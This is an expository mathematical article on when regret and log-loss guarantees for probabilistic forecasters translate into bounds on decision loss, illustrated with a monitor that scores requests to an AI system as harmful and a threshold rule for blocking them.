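# When guarantees proven for log loss fail to carry over to decision losses

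## What log loss, regret, calibration and decision loss measure

A predictive guarantee is a theorem that limits how badly a learning system can forecast. Many such guarantees in statistics, information theory and machine learning concern log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. People who use forecasts usually care instead about the losses that result from acting on them. The two quantities are related only under certain premises.

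### A monitor with one decision to make

Suppose a monitor reads each request to an AI system and gives a probability q that the request is harmful. The operator then blocks the request or lets it through. Blocking incurs a loss of 1 whether or not the request was harmful, for example because a reviewer has to look at it. Letting a request through incurs no loss if it was harmless and a loss of C if it was harmful. We call C the stakes and set it to 100 in the examples that follow.

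The best response to a forecast is the action that would minimise expected cost if the forecast were true. Blocking costs 1 for certain and allowing costs qC on average, so the best response is to block when q exceeds 1/C, here 1%. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives the threshold for any problem with two outcomes and two actions, which is 1/C with these costs. Meteorologists have used the same rule for decades, and *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather forecaster, credits it to papers by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. In their setting, a user should prepare for bad weather whenever its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss at risk. That ratio differs from user to user, so a forecast that is good enough for a user with a low threshold can be useless to one with a higher threshold.

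Hutter assumes that actions do not influence the environment. For the monitor, this means that blocking a request does not affect which requests arrive next. We also assume that the operator eventually learns whether each request was harmful, even if it was blocked.

### Log loss, KL divergence and proper losses

The monitor's log loss on one request is −ln q if the request is harmful and −ln(1 − q) if it is not. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. A forecast of q = 0.005 gives a loss of 5.30 nats on a harmful request and 0.005 nats on a harmless one.

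*Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998), a survey of forecasting without a known model, gives several reasons for the prominence of log loss. One is that it is convenient. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss over a sequence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. Another is that this total is also the length of the ideal compressed code for the data, so results about compression apply to prediction too. The cross-entropy loss popular in deep learning is essentially log loss, as Bao and Takatsu (2024) note in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*.

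Some log loss is unavoidable, because even the true probabilities leave the outcome uncertain. Suppose that requests of a certain kind are harmful with true probability p = 0.02. A monitor that gave exactly 0.02 would have an expected log loss of 0.0980 nats per request. One that gave 0.005 would have 0.1109. The difference, 0.0128 nats, is the excess log loss, and it equals the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the truth to the forecast:

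KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(0.02‖0.005), where harm is four times as common as forecast, is 0.0128, while KL(0.005‖0.02), where harm is a quarter as common as forecast, is 0.0082.

Excess log loss is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. This makes log loss *strictly proper*. A loss on forecasts is proper if reporting the true probability minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives log loss and squared error as the two most common examples. Many natural-looking losses are not proper. If the monitor's loss were the absolute difference between its forecast q and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), its expected loss at p = 0.02 would be 0.02 + 0.96q. This is lowest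 at q = 0, so a monitor trained on this loss would learn to forecast no risk.

### Decision loss and decision regret

Decision loss measures how bad an action is, given the outcome. On the requests with p = 0.02, blocking has a loss of 1 and allowing has an average loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2. Decision regret is the decision loss minus that of a stated comparator, usually someone who acts on the true probabilities. Here the comparator would block, so a monitor whose forecast leads the operator to allow the request has an average decision regret of 2 − 1 = 1.

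| Forecast q (truth 0.02, C = 100) | Excess log loss (nats) | Best response | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5951 | block | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | block | 0 |
| 0.011 | 0.0030 | block | 0 |
| 0.009 | 0.0050 | allow | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.0128 | allow | 1 |

The forecast of 0.5 has 46 times the excess log loss of the forecast of 0.005, yet it adds nothing to the operator's decision loss, because the decision depends only on which side of 1% the forecast falls. Hutter makes the same observation about umbrellas in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The forecaster announces a probability of rain, but the loss depends on whether one takes an umbrella.

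In general, the monitor's decision regret is zero if p and q lie on the same side of 1/C, and |pC − 1| if they lie on opposite sides. Needless blocking causes a regret of at most 1 per request, while wrongly allowing a request can cause a regret as high as C − 1, which is 99 here and grows without limit as C increases.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given forecast q, the outcome occurs with frequency q:

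P(harmful | forecast = q) = q, for every q that the forecaster uses

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so a calibrated predictor can still be far off on individual ones. Simeone (2026) points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a predictor that ignores its input and always gives the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated, just as the true probabilities are.

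To put numbers on that, let a quarter of all requests be of the kind with p = 0.02 and let the rest carry no risk. The base rate is then 0.005. A monitor that gives 0.005 to every request is calibrated, and its excess log loss averages only 0.0070 nats. But 0.005 is below the threshold, so the operator allows everything and pays 0.50 per request on average. Someone acting on the true probabilities would block the risky quarter and pay 0.25. (Decision calibration, a weaker condition, asks only that forecasts give the right average cost for the actions they lead to.)

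Real moderation models can also have good log loss and calibration but make poor decisions. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on whether they flagged or passed items from seven safety benchmarks, where about half the items were harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest average log loss and the lowest calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, but it missed 54% of the harmful content. Gemma-2-9B had a higher calibration error (0.168 against 0.127) but missed only 7.5%, though it raised false alarms on 27% of benign items against OLMo's 10%. Using the monitor's losses for misses and false alarms, the total decision loss on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items would be about 5,470 with OLMo and 870 with Gemma.

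Some of that difference comes from the decision rule and would shrink with a better one. The models in Hu's test gave whichever verdict had the higher predicted probability. This is the same as using a threshold of one half, which is optimal only when C = 2. In another of Hu's results, rescaling each general-purpose model's confidence with a single fitted parameter cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no verdicts, because the rescaling never moves a probability across one half. With a threshold of 1%, it could have changed many verdicts.

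### Two meanings of regret

Researchers use the word "regret" for two different comparisons, and a theorem about one can look very much like a theorem about the other. Samanta, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle*, define both for the same forecasting problem. Write qₜ for the forecast in round t, yₜ for the outcome and ℓ for the loss. Regret against the truth compares the forecaster with someone who knows the true probabilities pₜ:

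Σₜ E[ℓ(qₜ, yₜ) − ℓ(pₜ, yₜ)]

With log loss, this regret is total excess log loss. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026) uses the same kind of comparator for any bounded loss, including the loss from an action. When the loss is the loss from an action, the regret is decision regret as defined above.

Regret in hindsight needs no true probabilities. It takes the outcomes as they came, possibly from an adversary, and compares the forecaster with the best member of a fixed set of rival forecasters, or "experts":

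Σₜ ℓ(qₜ, yₜ) − min over experts e of Σₜ ℓ(eₜ, yₜ)

The set of predictors used for comparison has to be limited. As Merhav and Feder observe, for any fixed sequence some predictor gets every term right, so a comparison with all conceivable predictors would be hopeless.

Hindsight regret can differ widely from regret against the true probabilities. Suppose the calibrated monitor scores 1,000 requests, 250 of them risky, and exactly five turn out harmful. Let the experts be all monitors that give every request the same forecast. The best constant forecast in hindsight is 0.005, which is what the monitor gave, so its hindsight regret in log loss is zero. The monitor allowed everything, which was also the best constant action, with a loss of 500, compared with 1,000 for blocking everything. Its hindsight regret in decision loss is therefore zero too. Against the true probabilities, it has an expected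 7.0 nats of excess log loss and a decision regret of 250.

Hutter describes a tradeoff between expert and Bayesian guarantees. A guarantee relative to a set of experts holds for every sequence, but its usefulness depends on how well the experts predict. A Bayesian guarantee is relative to the best possible predictor, but it holds only in expectation and only for environments in a given class.

### Bayes mixtures, prior weight and realizability

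The usual forecaster in Bayesian results is a Bayes mixture. It starts from a class of models, each of which gives probabilities for the data, and assigns each model ν a prior weight w(ν), its share of initial belief. The mixture's probability for a sequence x is the weighted average:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

As outcomes arrive, the models that gave them high probability gain weight and the others lose it. If the monitor mixes two models with equal weight, one that always gives 0.02 and one that always gives 0.005, its first forecast is 0.0125. If the first request is harmful, the first model's weight rises to 0.8 and the next forecast is 0.017. If the request is harmless, the next forecast falls only to 0.0124, because a harmless request is much weaker evidence.

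Realizability is the assumption that the process generating the data is one of the models in the class. It fails for the two-model monitor on the traffic described earlier, because the true risk varies from request to request and neither model distinguishes between requests. Theorists often reply by making the class enormous. Hutter writes that for a sufficiently large class the assumption is "not a serious constraint", and the class that he and others have in mind contains every computable probability distribution. This is a strong answer in theory, but nobody can run such a mixture in practice. When the assumption fails, *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) instead treats the models in the class as experts and seeks a guarantee relative to the best of them.

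A large class raises the question of how to share out the prior weight. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives a model that takes K bits to describe a weight of 2^-K, where K is the length of the shortest program for it, so that simpler models start with more belief. A model that takes 100 bits has a prior weight of 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. That looks hopelessly small, but the quantity in the theorems is its negative logarithm:

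ln(1/w) = 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 nats

If the 100-bit model is the true one, the mixture's expected total excess log loss is at most 69.3 nats, however long the sequence runs. The bound is this small because it grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about learning safely from a demonstrator, one commenter objected that w is likely to be astronomically small, so a guarantee that worsens in proportion to 1/w might be useless. The commenter added that the usual aim is a logarithmic dependence.

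### From one ceiling to the other

The monitor's total log-loss regret is at most 69.3 nats, however long it runs, but this limit does not by itself bound the operator's decision regret. One forecast of 0.005 when the true probability was 0.02 added 0.0128 nats to the log-loss regret and one unit to the decision regret, and the limit allows about 5,400 such forecasts. Other patterns of error could produce different amounts of decision regret for the same 69.3 nats, and the amount also depends on C, which does not appear in the log loss.

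Bao and Takatsu ask in general whether a forecaster's shortfall on a proper loss can be related to its shortfall on the task the forecasts serve, and Hutter proves a bound of this type for decision losses between 0 and 1. Suppose the monitor's total excess log loss is at most B nats and the operator always chooses the best response to its forecasts. How large can total decision regret against the true probabilities be, and what assumptions about the model class, the size of the decision losses and the effect of actions on later events does the answer require?

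## How a bound on log loss becomes a bound on decision loss

Hutter proved that if every decision loss lies between 0 and 1, total expected decision regret is at most 2D + 2√(LD). Here D is the forecaster's total expected excess log loss, and L is the total expected decision loss of an informed operator, who acts on the true probabilities. For the mixture with a 100-bit true model, D is at most 69.3 nats. If the informed operator's expected loss over a million decisions is 10,000, an operator who acts on the mixture's forecasts loses at most 1,804 more on average. An older bound by Merhav and Feder is usually weaker but has a simpler, three-step proof.

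### Dominance

The mixture's probability for a sequence x is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(x), none of them negative. Keeping one term and dropping the rest can only make the sum smaller, so for every model ν in the class and every sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

Hutter calls this property dominance. Now let ν be the true process μ. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss on x minus the total log loss of the true probabilities. Its average over sequences drawn from μ is D, so D ≤ ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth. D is also the sum of the expected KL divergences of the individual forecasts. The bound does not depend on the sequence's length, and the outcomes may depend on one another in any way.

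Suppose every request has a true risk of 0.02, and the monitor mixes the constant forecasts 0.02 and 0.005 with equal weight. Its expected total excess log loss can never exceed ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The first forecast, 0.0125, contributes 0.0019 nats toward that limit.

A monitor could instead spread its prior smoothly over all constant risks between 0 and 1. No single risk then has positive weight, and the bound on D grows with the number of forecasts n, but only by about ½ ln n per unknown parameter. For a uniform prior and a true risk of 0.02, the formula in Hutter gives a bound of about 8 nats after a million requests.

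### Pinsker's inequality

The second step turns divergence into a distance between probabilities. For a single forecast, let d be the KL divergence from the truth to the forecast, and let a be the L1 distance, which is the sum over outcomes of the absolute differences in probability. Pinsker's inequality is

a ≤ √(2d)

The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, and for two outcomes the total variation distance is |p − q|. The inequality is almost exact near one half. When the true probability is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.5, a is 0.2 and √(2d) is 0.2007. The inequality is much looser for small probabilities. When the true probability is 0.02 and the forecast is 0.005, a is 0.03 and √(2d) is 0.160.

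Together with dominance, such an inequality limits how often the forecasts can be badly wrong. Hutter shows that the expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For ε = 0.1 and ln(1/w) = 69.3 nats, that is about 6,930 forecasts, however long the sequence runs. Pinsker's inequality halves this bound. If a forecast makes one outcome's probability too high by 0.1, it must make the others too low by 0.1 in total, so a is at least 0.2 and d is at least 0.02. With at least 0.02 of the 69.3 nats used by each such forecast, their expected number is at most about 3,466.

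An error of 0.1 is enormous for a monitor with a threshold of 1%. For errors of 0.01, Hutter's limit rises to 693,000 forecasts, which is not much comfort in a run of a million. (Sharper bounds exist for rare events.)

### The cost of acting on a wrong forecast

The third step concerns one decision. Let m be the best response to the truth p, and let s be the best response to the forecast q. Write ℓ(i, s) for the loss when the action is s and the outcome is i. The decision regret is

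Σᵢ pᵢ [ℓ(i, s) − ℓ(i, m)]

Since s is the best response to q, the same sum with qᵢ in place of pᵢ is zero or negative. Subtracting it can therefore only increase the total:

regret ≤ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) [ℓ(i, s) − ℓ(i, m)] ≤ R · a

R is the range of the loss, the gap between its largest and smallest possible values. Two values of the loss can differ by at most R, which gives the last inequality.

For the monitor with C = 100, the range R is 100. If the true probability of harm is 0.02 and the forecast is 0.005, the operator wrongly allows the request, and the regret is 1. The difference in loss is 99 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless, so the middle expression is 0.015 × 99 + 0.015 × 1 = 1.5, and R · a is 3. Replacing a by √(2d) raises the bound to 16, so most of the gap between the bound and the regret in this example comes from Pinsker's inequality.

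A small error in the forecast changes the action only when the true risk is near the threshold, where the two actions have almost the same expected loss. The error therefore adds little to the expected loss, even when it leads to the wrong action. If the true risk is 0.011 and the forecast is 0.009, the operator takes the wrong action, but this raises the expected loss by only 0.1.

### Merhav and Feder's bound

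Each decision has a regret of at most R√(2d), and the values of d sum to D in expectation. For a given D, a sum of n square roots is largest when all the terms are equal, so total regret satisfies

regret ≤ R√(2nD)

With R = 1, D = 69.3 and a million decisions, the bound is 11,774, or about 0.012 per decision. Total regret can keep growing, but no faster than √n, so the average per decision shrinks towards zero.

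### Hutter's bound

Merhav and Feder's bound does not depend on how well the informed operator does. When that operator loses little, the outcomes that matter are usually quite predictable, and a given error in probability adds more log loss there. Forecasting 0.4 when the truth is 0.6 adds 0.081 nats, while the same size of error adds 0.223 nats when the forecast is 0.2 and the truth is 0. A limit of 69.3 nats therefore allows fewer errors of the second kind.

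Hutter makes use of this with an inequality for a single decision. For losses between 0 and 1 and any positive number A,

loss on the forecast ≤ (1 + A) · informed loss + (2 + 1/A) · d

The proof reduces the general case to two outcomes and then checks the inequality by calculus. Summing over all decisions gives

regret ≤ A · L + D/A + 2D

Since A is free, we can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(D/L). Both A · L and D/A then equal √(LD), and the bound becomes

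regret ≤ 2D + 2√(LD)

With D = 69.3 and L = 10,000, the bound is 138.6 + 1,665.1, or about 1,804. Hutter also states a slightly tighter form, D + √(4LD + D²), which gives 1,736.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a much shorter proof of a similar result. The proof uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, to show that the square root of the forecaster's total loss exceeds the square root of L by at most √(2D). For the same numbers, the bound allows a regret of up to 2,493.

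The table compares the limits for a million decisions, with D = 69.3 nats and losses between 0 and 1.

| Informed loss L | Hutter, 2D + 2√(LD) | Merhav and Feder, √(2nD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | 11,774 |
| 100 | 305 | 11,774 |
| 10,000 | 1,804 | 11,774 |
| 500,000 | 11,913 | 11,774 |
| 900,000 | 15,935 | 11,774 |

For long sequences, Hutter's bound is tighter whenever the informed operator loses less than one half per decision on average. In this example, the two bounds are equal at L ≈ 488,000. For larger L, Merhav and Feder's bound is tighter, by at most a factor of √2 and an additive constant.

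The case L = 0 is easy to check by hand when the true process is deterministic and the operator guesses each outcome, losing 1 for a wrong guess. A wrong guess means that the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so every mistake adds at least ln 2 nats of log loss. A total of 69.3 nats therefore allows at most 100 mistakes, one for each bit of the true model.

### Can the bounds be improved?

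Merhav and Feder's bound on decision regret cannot be tightened in general. Hutter constructs a class in which one of the two outcomes is slightly more likely at every step, with probability ½(1 + ε), and each model specifies which outcome that is for every step. With equal prior weights, the mixture always forecasts one half, because the steps are independent and past outcomes don't help predict later ones. An operator who breaks every tie the wrong way has a regret of ε per decision. If ε is about 0.0118, then over a million decisions the log-loss regret D is about 69.3 nats and the decision regret is about 11,774, which matches Merhav and Feder's bound and the tighter form of Hutter's. For any deterministic predictor, some process in this class causes at least half that decision regret.

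The example depends on true probabilities that stay very close to the decision threshold. If the true probability always differs from the threshold by more than ε, a forecast can lead to the wrong action only when its error exceeds ε. The bound on the number of errors that large therefore also bounds the number of wrong actions. For guessing outcomes, where the threshold is one half, Hutter proves that total regret is at most ln(1/w)/ε². With ε = 0.1, this is 6,930 over an unlimited number of decisions, whereas the general bounds keep growing with the number of decisions.

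### The premises

The theorem rests on four premises, and each enters the proof at a different place.

The loss must be bounded, and its range must be modest. This premise enters in the third step, where R multiplies the distance between truth and forecast. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, extends the theorem to any finite range by rescaling the loss. If the smallest loss is zero, the result is

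regret ≤ 2RD + 2√(LRD)

The decision loss can change from one decision to the next or depend on past outcomes, as long as it stays within the same range.

In the monitor example, suppose a quarter of requests have a risk of 0.02 and the rest have none. The informed operator has a loss of 0.25 per request, or 250,000 per million. Suppose also that the mixture gives a prior weight of 2^-100 to the true model, which can tell the two kinds of request apart. (The forecaster has to see each request before giving a probability, and Hutter shows that the theorems still hold with such side information.) For C = 100, Hutter's bound on regret is about 97,100, which is informative because allowing everything has a regret of 250,000. Merhav and Feder's bound is 1.18 million, which is useless here because blocking everything has a regret of only 750,000. Hutter's bound becomes useless for the same reason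 once C passes about 2,400. Raising C changes only R and does not make any forecast worse.

The second premise is that the truth is in the class. Only the first step, which bounds D by ln(1/w), needs this premise. Pinsker's inequality and the argument about best responses hold for any two probability distributions, so they apply whatever the reason D is small. If the truth is outside the class but its total KL divergence to some model inside is at most c nats, then D is at most c plus ln(1/w) for that model. This bound helps only if c stays small as the sequence grows, and a fixed error of 0.001 nats per forecast makes c equal to 1,000 after a million forecasts.

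The third premise, that actions do not influence the data, is needed when we add up the decisions. The total regret is a sum of one-step regrets only if the operator and the informed operator face the same sequence of outcomes. If blocking a request leads an attacker to rephrase it, the two operators soon receive different requests, and the difference between their total losses includes the effects of earlier actions. Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss at each step may then no longer be the best policy, even for someone who knows the truth. A similar problem arises if nobody finds out whether blocked requests were harmful, because the forecaster's data then depend on the operator's actions and the mixture cannot update on the missing outcomes. If the outcomes only arrive late, Hutter expects the bounds to hold with D multiplied by the delay, but he does not prove it.

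The last premise limits the theorem's conclusion to an expected total, because D is an average over sequences and a sum over decisions. A result reported by Hutter deals with some of the uncertainty about the sequence. It shows that the total squared Hellinger distance exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c with probability at most e^(−c/2). For c = 10, this bound is 0.7%, so the total is very unlikely to be far above 69.3.

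Hutter writes that total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". The regret of a single decision is at most R√(2d), but the theorem doesn't keep d small at any particular moment, and much of the total that the theorem allows may fall on one forecast. This matters most when the decision is irreversible.

*Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) examines the future error of the simplicity-weighted mixture over all computable processes after a given past. The mixture's total error is small only in expectation, so its future error is small after most pasts but can be large after an atypical one. For any computable true process, the paper constructs a sequence of past outcomes along which the divergence of the next forecast eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Such pasts contribute little to D because they have a low probability under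 the true process, but that does not protect an operator who is in one.

### Guarantees relative to experts

Dominance holds for every sequence, so for log loss we can do without a true process altogether. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w(ν))

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any expert ν by at most ln(1/w), even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Acting on the mixture's forecasts does not give a similar guarantee for decisions.

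Suppose a mixture starts with equal weight on two experts, one that always gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.6 and one that always gives it 0.4. The operator guesses the likelier outcome under the mixture, guesses 1 if there is a tie, and loses 1 for each wrong guess. Let the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 for 1,000 rounds, starting with 0. The mixture's first forecast is 0.5, so the operator guesses 1 and is wrong. The forecast then falls to 0.48, so the operator guesses 0 and is wrong again. After that outcome the forecast returns to 0.5 and the pattern repeats. The operator makes 1,000 mistakes, while following either expert would have led to 500. Yet the mixture's hindsight regret in log loss is zero, because the mixture and both experts give the whole sequence the same probability.

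The third step of the proof averages the loss under the true probabilities, so the proof fails for a fixed sequence without a true process, which has no such probabilities. Merhav and Feder observe that acting on a log-loss forecast often works when the data are random but needs some modification for individual sequences. The usual modification is to randomise the action, because an adversary who can predict it can always choose the outcome for which it does worst.

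Expert algorithms typically choose at random, giving more weight to experts whose own decisions have done well. In *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998) make no assumption about where the sequence comes from and aim to make almost as few mistakes as the best expert. In *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998) pursue the same goal for other losses and a finite set of experts.

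Hutter quotes a bound of this kind for guessing binary outcomes. With N experts, of whom the best has a total loss of L*, the algorithm's expected extra loss is at most

2.8 ln N + 4√(L* ln N)

This bound looks much like Hutter's, with ln N in place of D. For 2^100 experts and L* = 10,000, it gives 3,524, about twice the earlier bound of 1,804, but it holds for every sequence, and the expectation is only over the algorithm's random choices.

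But L* depends on the choice of experts. On the alternating sequence, with one expert who always guesses 1 and another who always guesses 0, the bound allows about 576 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, even though anyone who noticed the pattern would soon stop making mistakes.

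## Rare events and very large costs

Both bounds on decision regret grow with R, the range of the decision loss. For the monitor, R equals C, which was 100 in most of the examples so far. Some harms cost far more than 100 times as much as a review, and these harms are often rare.

Suppose C is 1,000,000, so the operator should block any request with a risk above one in a million. Some requests have a true risk of 1 in 100,000, but the monitor's estimate is 1 in 10 million. The operator therefore allows them at an average cost of 10, when blocking would have cost 1, so the decision regret is 9 per request. The excess log loss is 0.000036 nats per request, so a limit of 69.3 nats allows 1.9 million such mistakes.

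Pinsker's inequality, applied as before, bounds the regret by R√(2d), which is about 8,500 per request. This bound is true but useless, since an operator who blocks every request never has a regret above 1.

### Log loss as a sum over thresholds

We can find a better bound by considering many operators who read the same forecast but have different stakes, so each has its own threshold c = 1/C. Dividing each operator's losses by C puts them on one scale. The regret is then |p − c| when c lies between the forecast q and the true probability p, and zero otherwise.

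Now let the forecast start at p and move gradually to q. When it passes c, the excess log loss KL(p‖c) is growing at the rate |p − c|/(c(1 − c)). It was zero at the start, so adding up the growth gives

KL(p‖q) = ∫ |p − c| · 1/(c(1 − c)) dc, over all c between q and p

The excess log loss is thus a weighted sum of the decision regrets of every operator whose threshold c lies between the forecast and the true probability. The weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 when c is one half and about a million when c is one in a million.

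Under mild conditions, every proper loss for two outcomes can be written this way, and only the weights differ. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, trace the idea to Shuford and colleagues (1966) and a more general version to Schervish (1989). They take the formula for the regret at one threshold from Buja and colleagues (2005). Squared error has a weight of 2 at every threshold. A loss with all its weight at a single threshold is the decision loss of one operator.

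Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes follows from replacing the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) in the integral with its minimum value, 4, which gives KL(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)². The bound is so loose in the example because the weights at thresholds between the forecast and the truth range from 100,000 to 10 million.

### The largest regret for a given excess log loss

The integral grows as the forecast moves away from the truth. For an operator with fixed stakes, the wrong forecast with the least excess log loss is therefore one right at the threshold. To cause a regret of r by wrongly allowing a request, the true risk has to be (1 + r)/C. The excess log loss is then at least

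KL((1 + r)/C ‖ 1/C) ≈ [(1 + r) ln(1 + r) − r]/C

The approximation is good when r is much smaller than C. Reid and Williamson derive the corresponding bound for any proper loss and show that it is the best possible.

With C = 1,000,000 and an excess log loss of 0.000036 nats, the largest possible regret is about 17, down from the earlier bound of 8,500. This maximum occurs when the true risk is about 18 in a million and the forecast is just under one in a million. The actual regret in the example was 9.

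Since blocking everything has a regret of at most 1, a guarantee is of little use until it goes below 1. Setting r = 1 in the formula gives the accuracy this takes, which is about 0.39/C nats per decision. The table compares this with the accuracy that Pinsker's inequality would demand. The last column shows how many decisions it takes before a total limit of 69.3 nats guarantees an average regret of at most 1, using the sharp bound. (The bound applies to averages too, because the largest regret is a concave function of the excess log loss.)

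| Stakes C | Nats per decision, Pinsker | Nats per decision, sharp bound | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0039 | 17,700 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^-9 | 0.000039 | 1.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10^-13 | 0.00000039 | 180 million |

At the highest stakes, the accuracy requirement from Pinsker's inequality is almost 800,000 times stricter than the operator needs. But even the sharp requirement tightens in proportion to C, as does the number of decisions needed.

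A better loss is unlikely to remove this dependence on C, because each request provides very little evidence about the probability of a rare event. Suppose the true risk is two in a million and we want to rule out one in a million. Each request provides 0.00000039 nats of evidence on average, the same KL divergence as before. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 3 nats, or about 7.8 million requests.

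Testing a monitor is difficult for the same reason. If we test the forecast of 1 in 10 million on 100,000 requests whose true risk is 1 in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that none is harmful. In that case, the bad forecast's total log loss is about 1 nat lower than the true probability's.

### Log loss and squared loss

Log loss nevertheless protects decisions about rare events much better than squared loss does. A forecast of 0.0000001 when the true probability is 0.00001 has the same error, 0.0000099, as a forecast of 0.4999901 when the true probability is 0.5, so the excess squared loss is the same. The excess log loss is over 180,000 times larger for the first forecast.

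To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the excess squared loss must be at most 1/C², whereas the excess log loss must be at most about 0.39/C. Suppose a learner's excess loss is known to be at most 1/n after n examples. With C = 1,000,000, this bound guarantees a regret of at most 1 after about 2.6 million examples for log loss and after a trillion for squared loss.

A guarantee for log loss also covers squared loss, since the excess squared loss is at most half the excess log loss. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) extends this bound to every smooth, proper and convex loss for two outcomes, with a constant that depends on the loss.

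The same difference appears in *first-order* bounds, which grow with the loss of the best policy instead of the number of decisions. Hutter's bound is first-order because of its term √(LD). In *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021) studied learners that fit a model of each action's expected loss and then choose the action with the lowest predicted loss. They proved that fitting by least squares can't give a first-order bound in general, even when the model class contains the true model.

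Their counterexample has only two situations, two actions and two candidate models. For any number of examples n above 100 million, the best policy has an expected loss of at most 128/n. With probability at least 1/10, the policy based on least squares loses at least 1/(32√n) more than the best policy. For a trillion examples, this extra loss is at least 3.1 × 10^-8, over 200 times the best policy's loss. If the learner fits the same models by log loss, Foster and Krishnamurthy's general bound limits the extra loss to about 10^-9, with probability 90%.

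The proof uses the *triangular discrimination*, which divides each squared error by the size of the probabilities involved:

Σ (p − q)²/(p + q)

This quantity is at most twice the KL divergence, by an inequality that Foster and Krishnamurthy credit to Topsøe. For a single probability it follows that

|p − q| ≤ √(2(p + q) · KL(p‖q))

The factor p + q makes the bound much tighter for rare events. In the one-in-a-million example, the bound limits the forecast's error to 0.000027, while Pinsker's inequality limits it only to 0.0043. The monitor's regret is at most C|p − q|, so the new limit on regret is 27, not far above the sharp value of 17. Because p isn't known in advance, Foster and Krishnamurthy replace p + q with the expected loss of the best policy, which is why that loss appears in the final bound.

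*Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch (Offline) Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later applied the same tool to agents that learn from a fixed set of past data. *Eluder dimension* (2026) turned the inequality into a general condition on losses and proved that log loss satisfies it.

Foster and Krishnamurthy also drop the assumption that the operator eventually learns whether a blocked request was harmful. In their main setting, the contextual bandit, the learner observes only the loss of the action it took. Their algorithm, FastCB, usually takes the action with the lowest predicted loss but sometimes tries another, with a probability that shrinks as the gap in predicted loss grows. A monitor using FastCB would occasionally allow a request that looks dangerous, to find out whether it is.

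If A is the number of actions, B the limit on log-loss regret and L* the total expected loss of the best policy, FastCB's expected regret is at most

40√(L* · A · B) + 600 · A · B

With two actions, B = 69.3 and L* = 10,000, this is about 130,000, compared with 1,804 for Hutter's bound with full feedback. Both numbers assume losses between 0 and 1, so they would be higher at the monitor's stakes.

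In experiments on over 500 datasets, the choice of loss mattered more than the rule for trying other actions. Foster and Krishnamurthy replaced squared loss with log loss in an older algorithm and saw a net gain of 55 datasets (the number on which the new version was significantly better minus the number on which it was significantly worse). Changing the rule as well gave a net gain of 11 over the log-loss version. However, they also switched from a linear to a logistic model when they changed the loss, which may account for part of the improvement.

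### Ties and the square root

Near the threshold, even the sharp bound on regret scales with the square root of the excess log loss. With C = 100 again and a forecast just under 0.01, a true risk of 0.011 gives a regret of 0.1 and an excess log loss of 0.000049 nats. A true risk of 0.0101 gives a regret of 0.01 and an excess log loss of 0.0000005 nats, so the regret is 10 times smaller and the excess log loss is about 100 times smaller.

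The two actions have equal expected loss at the threshold, so the regret from choosing the wrong one grows in proportion to the distance of the true risk from the threshold. Excess log loss has a curved minimum where the forecast equals the true risk, so near that point it grows with the square of the difference between them.

Other proper losses have the same problem. Bao and Takatsu prove that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, no bound on the distance between true and estimated probabilities can shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss.

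In *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) obtain a similar limit directly for decisions. They study surrogate losses, which a learner minimises in place of the decision loss because they are easier to optimise. If the surrogate is smooth and curves upwards everywhere, its bound on decision regret is at least a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate loss when that excess is small.

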